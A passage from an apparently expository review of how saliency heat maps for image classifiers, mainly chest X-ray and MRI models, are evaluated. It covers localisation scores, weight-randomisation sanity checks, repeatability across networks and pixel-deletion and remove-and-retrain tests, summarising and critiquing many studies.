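A larger network might produce better maps because it can learn more detailed features. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this with 11 models of 6.9 million to 302.8 million weights. Nine were CNNs from the ResNet and DenseNet families, which slide filters across the image. The other two were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

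The study used 4,369 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, 12,047 from a pneumothorax collection, and 7,390 photographs of cats and dogs. It applied five methods to each model: gradient maps, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values), and feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and measures how much the model's performance changes.

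Their main score doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the share of the map's $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the outline. A second score averages the share of positive attribution inside the outline and the share of negative attribution outside it.

The largest model of a family did best in 11 of 90 statistical comparisons of model size. A smaller model matched or beat it in 31, and there was no significant difference in the other 48. Most of the differences were negligible or small. But half of the comparisons used the second score, which stayed close to 0.5, the value expected from random attribution, for three of the five methods. Those comparisons had little chance of revealing an advantage for larger models, so the evidence that size doesn't help comes mostly from the first score.

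For pneumothorax, the models reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87, but only 0.9% to 3.3% of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the outlines. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the annotated regions, but acknowledge that small outlines also lower the scores. The pneumothorax outlines covered an average of 1.4% of the image, compared with 18.1% for COVID-19 and 29.7% for the pets.

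If pixels are ranked at random, the expected score equals the share of the image inside the outline. For pneumothorax that share is about 0.014, assuming every scored image had an outline, so the best result, 0.033, is more than twice chance. The best pet result, 0.458, is only about one and a half times chance. The pneumothorax maps were still useless for finding a collapsed lung, but their low scores are weaker evidence of a shortcut than they first appear.

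### Whose fault is a poor match?

If a pneumothorax network relies on the chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain and fail the localisation test. A misleading map can score just as low when the network does rely on the collapsed lung. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor score can come from a bad network, a bad saliency method, or both, and that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which. They worry most that people will reject a sound network because of a faulty map.

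*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, makes the same point about judging maps by eye. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that scoring maps against an expert's outline is unfair to explanation methods, because the outline is independent of the network. A method that faithfully shows a network's strange reasoning gets a lower score.

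The averaging fault that Draelos and Carin found in Grad-CAM probably doesn't explain the results of Saporta and colleagues, because it doesn't occur in standard DenseNets. The remaining possible causes are the coarse grid, the large area of the image that each grid cell depends on, the conversion of the map into a shape, and the network itself.

The coarse grid can't fully explain the pneumothorax results either. Each cell in Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid covers 2% of the image, more than the average pneumothorax outline. But integrated gradients assign a value to every pixel, and they did no better than 0.032.

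How well a map matches the disease also depends on chance in training. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained the same models five times with different random starting weights, and the overlap between the peaks of the maps and the CheXpert outlines varied substantially. Results from one trained network are therefore weak evidence about either an architecture or a map method.

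### A good match without the network

Diseases tend to appear in particular places. The heart is near the middle of a chest X-ray, so a box drawn there will overlap an enlarged heart even if no network has analysed the image. Qiu measured how much of a localisation score comes from position alone by comparing a box around the highlighted region with three others of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random and one fixed at the centre. Qiu used the highest-scoring of these three as the control for each finding.

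The main test used 984 boxes that a radiologist had drawn on ChestX-ray14, another public collection. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. Each method was compared with a control, a box of the right size placed without using the heat map. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet scored 0.533 and its control 0.363. CAM, an older method that weights the feature maps by the network's final weights, scored 0.484 and its control 0.371. The controls therefore scored about two-thirds as high as Grad-CAM and three-quarters as high as CAM.

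On a looser measure, the control was correct for every case of cardiomegaly. Qiu set cardiomegaly aside, and the two methods reliably beat their controls on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. On CheXlocalize, they did so on two or three findings, usually out of eight. Three radiologists, tested in the same way, beat their own controls on four to seven findings, so it is possible to pass the test. However, the radiologists' lead over the maps depends heavily on the set-up. On IoU, the radiologists beat the control on seven of eight findings when the other two radiologists' outlines served as the reference, but on only four of eight when the roles were reversed.

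Box size also affects the scores. If a box has $\rho$ times the area of the outline, the overlap is at most the area of the outline and the combined area is at least that of the box, so the IoU cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At the usual threshold of half the map's range, CAM's boxes typically had 5.92 times the area of the outline, which limits the IoU to 0.17 even for a perfectly placed box.

At that threshold, Grad-CAM got 56.9% of all the boxes right and CAM 52.7%. With the best threshold tested for each method, CAM got 58.8% and Grad-CAM 58.1%. On a DenseNet, the two methods weight the last feature maps in the same proportions, so the original gap probably reflected the threshold more than any difference in what the methods detect. But a higher threshold also roughly halved the share of CAM's boxes that reached an IoU of 0.5.

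A good match between a map and the disease doesn't show what the network used. The clearest evidence is a map that Qiu made without the network. A separate model, which had never seen a disease label, rated how unusual each patch of an X-ray was compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The resulting map scored 0.504, between CAM and Grad-CAM. Arun and colleagues had similarly found that an average of lesion masks did about as well as most heat maps.

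Multiplying this map by the CAM map raised the share of correct boxes to 63.6%, higher than either CAM or Grad-CAM. But when Qiu covered patches of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, the combined map matched those changes worst of the three. This makes sense because much of its information about location came from a model that was not used for the diagnosis. Tests that delete highlighted pixels directly examine whether the classifier depends on them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, accordingly treats localisation as a measure of plausibility.

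### Maps as pointers

One reply is that clinicians use the maps to locate disease, so a localisation test is the right test regardless of what it fails to show about the network. Saporta and colleagues note that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use localisation methods to show where the disease is. For a radiologist who only wants to know where to look, it makes no practical difference whether the network or the saliency method caused a misplaced highlight.

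This reply is correct as far as it goes, but the maps often fail to meet the standard it sets. They perform worst on small lesions, where a pointer would presumably be most useful. The main comparisons also cover only X-rays on which the finding was present. Every map has a brightest pixel, so when the classifier raises a false alarm, the map will still point the radiologist to a spot where there is no finding. And if a pointer is all that anyone wants, it doesn't have to explain the classifier. The combined map is then a real improvement, and a network trained on radiologists' outlines might be better still. Saporta and colleagues released their outlines partly to help researchers develop such networks.

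Heat maps are usually offered as more than a way to locate disease. Harvard Medical School's account of the study, *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, states that they could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. A heat map can do this only if it is faithful to the model, and a high IoU can't establish that.

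## Do the maps depend on what the network learned, and do they stay steady?

A heat map can match a lesion without depending on the diagnostic network, as Qiu's map of unusual patches did. One way to check for this is to erase what the network has learned and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't explain anything the network learned.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the randomisation test. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computed the map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original using SSIM and several other similarity scores. Their main example was Inception v3, a CNN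 trained to recognise objects in photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also tested small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps showed no real change however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear because, by SSIM, its maps of the photographs stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

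In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its map stayed the same as before, the map would explain nothing about how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

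The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but its positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. This happens because, when the baseline is black, the method multiplies a gradient by the image itself. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 10 and 10, and gradients 1, −2, 3 and −1. The products are 0, 0, 30 and −10. With random gradients of 2, 1, −2 and 3, the products become 0, 0, −20 and 30. Both signs have flipped, but a display that ignores signs still highlights the same two bright pixels.

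Some of the maps also look like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object a person expects to see highlighted, so Adebayo and colleagues warn that viewers may mistake them for an explanation of the network's answer.

### Objections to the test

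Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in a picture, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for an untrained network may well do the same. Similar maps are then weak evidence against the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of objects. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation also passed a test on digits, in which the network had to detect whether the bottom half was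 missing.

This evidence covers only two methods and consists of sample maps compared by eye. It still refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. But a clinician needs a method that depends on the weights for the task at hand, and Adebayo and colleagues found tasks where guided backpropagation did not. A chest X-ray contains many structures besides the lesion, so it is arguably closer to the espresso and the baboon than to a lone digit, and a failure there would be harder to attribute to the image. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they examined pass it on suitable tasks.

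Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. SSIM depends on the covariance of the two maps. If a method produces random noise, the covariance and the SSIM are both about 0, so the method gets an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, so this probably inflates their scores.

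Their other objection is that randomising the weights from the top down leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. If one group of inputs to a unit is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more once the weights are random.

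Many CNNs also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map shouldn't change much in that case.

This objection is much weaker at the last stage of the test, when every weight is random, and guided backpropagation still failed there. Several members of the group helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the test, but the point about noise is a mathematical result and holds regardless of who benefits. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to randomisation, not to rank the methods whose maps do.

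### Revised versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise before comparing the maps, and also randomises the network from the bottom up.

The other repair does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into $B$ bins and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

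$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random. If 70% of a map's values fall in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads them evenly, it rises to 1.39, and the score is 0.45/0.94, or about 0.48. The idea is that a random network has nothing to explain, so its map should be less orderly.

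With noise reduction, the gradient-based methods did worse and guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the original differences. The entropy version changed the ranking more, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

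Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are, for example whether they give consistent results after a minor disturbance and different ones after a major disturbance. The original test and both revisions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. All of the explanation methods responded to randomisation to some extent, so they passed on a yes-or-no basis, but they all scored poorly in absolute terms.

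The randomisation test therefore works best as a minimum requirement. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a recent brain tumour study, uses it this way, alongside other measures, in 47 patients. The study cautions that these measures are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the randomisation test to radiology as one of four criteria. The other three were whether the maps locate the disease, whether they stay similar when the same architecture is trained twice (repeatability), and whether they stay similar across two architectures (reproducibility). They used 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax collection and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection.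 Both that paper and the journal version, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), concluded that each of the eight methods failed at least one criterion.

For pneumothorax, the AUPRC ranged from 0.024 for smoothed integrated gradients to 0.224 for XRAI, the variant that ranks whole segments of the image. A U-Net trained on outlines of the disease reached 0.404. Arun and colleagues also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images and used the result as the map for every patient. This average map scored 0.142, and XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better.

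For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.465 for the average picture and 0.596 for RetinaNet, a network trained on boxes around the disease. Again, only XRAI scored higher than the average picture. The trained localisers learned from marked lesions, so they are not a fair standard for judging explanations, but Arun and colleagues recommend them when the aim is to find the lesion.

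Randomising the network sometimes made its maps better at finding disease. For pneumonia, maps from SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients overlapped better with the marked boxes after randomisation than before.

To decide how much a map had to change to pass the randomisation test, Arun and colleagues calculated the average similarity (SSIM) of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair made with the same method. A method passed if randomising all the weights brought the SSIM between its new and original maps below that average.

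| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Result | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fail | 0.173 (0.200) | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fail | 0.253 (0.315) | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fail | 0.230 (0.212) | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fail | 0.324 (0.600) | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Pass | 0.369 (0.542) | Pass |
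| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fail | 0.723 (0.646) | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Pass | 0.234 (0.299) | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Pass | 0.494 (0.564) | Pass |

Five methods, including the plain gradient, failed on pneumothorax, and two failed on pneumonia. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both, although they had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Arun and colleagues note that guided backpropagation fell below its threshold only when the randomisation reached the lowest layer.

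Several of these results are too close to the threshold to rely on. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, and the gradient failed by 0.011. The spread that Arun and colleagues report around each of these scores is at least four times the margin, so another 50 pairs might easily have reversed the result. The thresholds also differ between methods, so the gradient failed and guided Grad-CAM passed even though the gradient's map changed more (an SSIM of 0.250 against 0.409).

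### Why the best localiser failed

XRAI located the disease best in both collections but clearly failed the randomisation test in both. It probably failed because the borders of its segments come from the X-ray, so they stay the same when the weights are randomised, and maps built from the same segments look alike.

Arun and colleagues describe XRAI as invariant to the trained weights, but their localisation results contradict this. In both collections, XRAI's maps located the disease significantly better with a trained network than with a random one. The ranking of the segments must therefore depend on the weights to some extent, even though the overall map changes too little for XRAI to pass the test. SSIM measures how alike two maps look overall, so it can stay high even when the hottest patch has moved from the lung to the shoulder.

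### Must two networks share an explanation?

Arun and colleagues trained Inception v3 twice to test repeatability and compared it with DenseNet121 to test reproducibility. They set the minimum SSIM at 0.5, halfway between no similarity and identity. They also compared the maps' agreement with that between two separately trained localisers.

On pneumothorax, repeatability ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, and only XRAI and guided Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5. Two U-Nets agreed at 0.976. Reproducibility ranged from 0.169 for the gradient to 0.487 for XRAI, so every method fell below 0.5. The pneumonia maps were steadier, with XRAI reaching 0.836 for repeatability, slightly above RetinaNet's 0.802, and 0.754 for reproducibility. SmoothGrad scored lowest on both measures, at 0.270 and 0.184.

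These standards are questionable. The U-Net's score is probably high partly because a pneumothorax is small, and two mostly black masks have an SSIM close to 1 almost regardless of what is in their white areas. The midpoint of 0.5, on the other hand, is too low. XRAI passed on pneumothorax with 0.643, but random pairs of XRAI maps in the randomisation test averaged 0.631. By this measure, two networks' maps of the same patient were hardly more alike than one network's maps of different patients. On pneumonia, XRAI's 0.836 is well above the random-pair average of 0.646, so its maps there were fairly repeatable.

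It's also unclear why maps of different networks should agree. Two equally accurate networks might detect pneumothorax differently, one from the edge of the collapsed lung and the other from the chest drain, and faithful maps of them would look different. Arun and colleagues concede that nothing requires explanations to be the same across models, but they consider some robustness an ideal trait.

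A map can easily score well on either repeatability or the randomisation test alone without explaining anything. The average picture of past lesions never changes, so it is perfectly repeatable but would fail the randomisation test completely. Random static would pass the randomisation test but would not be repeatable.

The case for repeatability is strongest when the map is supposed to reveal something about the disease. If a researcher is looking for a new sign of disease and retraining the network moves the highlighted region, the first map was poor evidence for the sign, even if it was faithful to the first network. A hospital that updates its software might also reasonably want to know why the highlighted region moved when the diagnosis stayed the same. Averaging the maps of many networks, as Saporta and colleagues did, gives a steadier map, but the averaged map no longer explains any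 one of those networks.

### Bones, buttons and heart scans

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same four criteria to six saliency methods, using X-rays of the arm from shoulder to hand. They used radiologists as the standard instead of an arbitrary midpoint. The abnormalities in the X-rays included fractures, arthritis and orthopedic hardware.

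The methods' AUPRC ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, compared with an average of 0.816 for the radiologists. The IoU between maps was 0.427 to 0.551 for repeatability and 0.250 to 0.502 for reproducibility, compared with an average of 0.613 for the radiologists. The maps' repeatability was therefore not far below the radiologists' figure, although people marking the same fracture share a target, and two networks may not.

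Five of the six methods, including XRAI, passed the randomisation test, and smoothed integrated gradients failed. In an earlier conference abstract by the same group, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), smoothed integrated gradients passed, along with the gradient and ordinary integrated gradients, and the other three failed. Both versions used the MURA collection of X-rays, yet four of the six verdicts changed, so a list of which methods pass is clearly fragile. In both versions, no method met all four criteria.

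Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*. Their networks detect foreign objects, such as buttons, on chest X-rays, and a structure that appears on a heart MRI when the scan is at the wrong angle. These are problems with the image, not diseases. The researchers repeated the training, changed the architecture and randomised the networks. In a repeated version of the pointing game, NormGrad, which combines the strength of a layer's features with that of their gradients, scored 0.863 on the X-rays and 0.778 on the heart scans.

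To measure consistency across architectures, Ozer and colleagues introduced a "difference of means", which was only 0.001 for the X-rays and 0.005 for the heart scans. But two averages can be almost equal when the individual maps disagree. A button is also an easy case, since little else in the image helps a network detect it. These results show that maps can be fairly dependable when the target is distinct and local, which is often not true of disease.

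### Small changes to one image

In a comparison of two networks, a difference could come from either the networks or the maps. Keeping the network fixed and changing the image slightly avoids this problem. The map should usually change if the prediction changes, and stay roughly the same if it doesn't. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration also include consistency in their scorecard for explanations.

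In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested seven common saliency methods on 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 7,022 MR images from a brain tumour collection. They used a prediction-saliency correlation, which is high when the map and the prediction change together and near 0 when their changes are unrelated.

On the chest X-rays, the best method scored only 0.25 for sensitivity, which measures whether the map changes when the prediction changes. The best score for robustness, which measures whether the map stays steady when the prediction is unchanged, was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). The maps were therefore only weakly related to the predictions.

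Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without knowing how its model worked. They altered the X-rays so that the prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% while the heat map stayed the same. A radiologist would have seen the usual map next to a less reliable diagnosis. Rescaling each map before display can contribute to this failure because it hides a uniform drop in its values.

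Two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of X-rays could not reliably spot the altered images either, and fewer than 44.8% of their answers were correct. However, Zhang and colleagues used their own networks' weights to find changes that would expose a weakness. Their correlations therefore describe how badly a map can fail to match a prediction, and ordinary differences in exposure or positioning might have less effect.

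## Do the highlighted pixels drive the prediction?

The randomisation test can show that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it highlights the pixels that drive the prediction. To test this, researchers remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and run the network again. If the prediction depended on them, the network's score should fall.

### Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping

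The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and records the network's probability after each step. Suppose an X-ray has four regions and the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. Removing the regions one at a time in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing them in another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

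The score is the area under this curve. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the first map's area is the average height of each step, added up and divided by four:

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1}{4} = 0.325$$

The second map's area is 0.575. A lower area is better, so the first map wins.

The insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. A higher insertion area is better. If the first map produces scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its insertion area is 0.65.

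Pixel flipping is an older version of the deletion test, named after experiments that switched black pixels to white and vice versa. Its usual score is the average fall in the output over $L$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and researchers average the result over many images. The two maps above score 0.54 and 0.34. Some researchers also remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, the output should then fall slowly.

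### What should replace a removed pixel?

A CNN needs a value at every position, so removing a pixel means replacing it with another value. Covering part of a scan with a black square produces an image unlike the whole scans the network was trained on. The network's score may fall for that reason, even if the square covered nothing important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

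In a medical scan, the replacement may also look like anatomy. Air appears black on an X-ray, so a black patch over an opacity might look like healthy lung or a pneumothorax. On a brain MRI, it might look like the background outside the head. Filling the patch with the mean brightness avoids extreme values, but a grey patch on a dark lung can resemble an opacity. Blurring keeps the surrounding brightness and removes fine detail, which would hide a hairline fracture but leave a large opacity visible. Inpainting fills the gap with plausible tissue, usually generated by a second model. This makes the image less strange, but the second model may recreate the disease from the surrounding pixels.

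In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. They used a transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested it on 116 scans. A transformer can leave a patch out of the calculation altogether, which is called attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas for random removal and for three of the saliency methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others.

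| Order of removal | Black | Scan's minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the test could barely distinguish any map from random removal. This fill was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, far darker than anything in the scans. The area of 0.355 is close to the 1/3 that a network would average across the three classes if it gave the same three probabilities for every image, which suggests that the network stopped responding to the scan almost as soon as masking began. Filling with the scan's own minimum, which is closer to what most people would call black, worked much better.

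In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with every fill, and the gaps between them were well within the margin of error. The fill mostly changed whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The network was also right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to more accurate networks.

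Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from its maps being specific to one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps over the three classes, the deletion area with attention masking (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for random removal. They therefore recommend comparing class-specific methods separately from those that produce one map for all classes.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

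Hooker and colleagues address the masking problem with ROAR, a test that retrains the network. It computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network has learned to ignore the fill, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the replaced pixels carried information.

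The test used three collections of photographs, with five new networks for each setting. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

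However, because ROAR retrains the network, it measures how much information about the label is left in the images, and the original network may not have relied on the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant clue is gone. If pneumonia shows in both lungs and the map marks only one, the retrained network can learn to use the other.

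Hooker and colleagues take a demonstration on artificial data as proof that retraining is needed, but it can be read as evidence against that conclusion. Their data had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and they ranked the 12 useless features first. Removing those 12 without retraining quickly ruined the predictions. With retraining (ROAR), accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

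But all the features shared a common source of noise, and a model can use a "useless" feature to subtract it. If $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, then $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, and masking $x_2$ spoils the answer. The original model probably did depend on some of those 12 features, so the test without retraining was right about the model. (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list pixel flipping among the methods that credit such features, which they consider a fault.)

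ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and it scores a method over a whole collection of images, so a radiologist can't use it to check whether the map for one patient is faithful.

### ROAD, and the advantage of blurry maps

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD, which avoids retraining by replacing removed pixels in a way that is harder for the network to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The rankings of attribution methods were then very similar with and without retraining. Their rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first.

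Both tests nevertheless reward maps for being blurry. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) point out in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, because the blur is computed without using the network. A sound test therefore shouldn't systematically give the blurred version a better score. When they applied a standard blur to maps from three collections of photographs, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, though some of the gains were small.

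The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible for the difference in accuracy. On photographs of birds, the retrained network had an accuracy of 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither choice used any information about the network. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from nearby pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

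*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on another collection, where smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR performance to about Grad-CAM's level. Some of Grad-CAM's success on such tests may therefore come from its coarse grid. Coarseness may also explain some of the success of the two best-performing methods in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, which tended to remove whole objects.

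### Brain tumours and knees

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) tested 16 heat map methods on CNNs that grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or high grade. Each patient has four kinds of MRI scan, and some show the grade more clearly than others. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on the scan taken with a contrast agent. A map for this task therefore has to highlight the right scan as well as the right place.

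Some methods highlight many more pixels than others, which could distort a comparison of their deletion areas. Jin and colleagues therefore subtracted each map's deletion area from the area for random removal. The average advantage over random removal ranged from 0.05 for the plain gradient to 0.37 for LIME.

They also ran a test that needs no masking, using artificial tumours that were round for lower grade and irregular for high grade. In the training data, the shape on the contrast scan always matched the label, and the shape on another scan, called FLAIR, matched it 70% of the time. When the two scans disagreed, the trained network's prediction matched the contrast scan almost every time. A faithful map should therefore put its heat on the tumour in that scan. Guided backpropagation put the most heat there, 49% on average, and Grad-CAM put the least, 2%. LIME, which did best on the deletion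 test, put only 5% there. The score does penalise coarse maps, since their heat spills over the edge of a small tumour.

In a follow-up, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (2022), Jin, Li and colleagues set out five requirements for an explanation. It should be understandable, clinically relevant, truthful to the network, useful for spotting wrong predictions, and quick to compute. They insist on checking truthfulness before plausibility, because doctors tend to assume the map is truthful and then accept or reject the prediction based on how plausible the map looks.

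The follow-up used five glioma networks and five networks that detect tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. On gliomas, the five best methods beat random removal by about 0.5. On knees, every method scored between −0.05 and 0, so none did better than random. The methods' rankings on the two tasks were not significantly correlated.

The two tasks are hard to compare because Jin and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with 0 on the brain scans but with the mean brightness on the knee scans. They also measured accuracy on the brain task and AUROC on the knee task. In the knee examples they plot, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.78 whichever pixels they removed, close to the networks' original 0.79. Either the maps missed the evidence, or the grey fill left enough of it visible for the networks to perform almost as well.

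The high glioma scores also need careful interpretation. In the best example, removing pixels at random gave an area of 0.87, while removing those highlighted by the map gave 0.18. With two possible grades, a network that guessed would be right about half the time. An accuracy as low as 0.18 means masking pushed the network towards the wrong answer, perhaps by making it assign nearly every masked scan to the rarer grade. Masking the highlighted pixels did affect the prediction, but not simply by removing evidence.

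Even repeating the test on the same task gave different results. Guided backpropagation beat random removal by 0.21 in the first study and by 0.53 in the second, for which Jin and colleagues trained new glioma networks. They conclude that none of the 16 methods is adequate for clinical use. The maps also did little to expose wrong predictions. On gliomas, some methods' maps agreed better with the tumour outline when the prediction was right, but the scores for right and wrong predictions largely overlapped.

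### Metrics that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the metrics used to evaluate saliency maps. They used one CNN, 10,000 small photographs, four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the network. On pixel flipping, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when they replaced pixels with the mean colour, but SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked first when they used random colours.

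Removing the least relevant pixels first roughly reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest this is because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean does little harm. They also suggest that replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean only changes the contrast and doesn't erase the edge.

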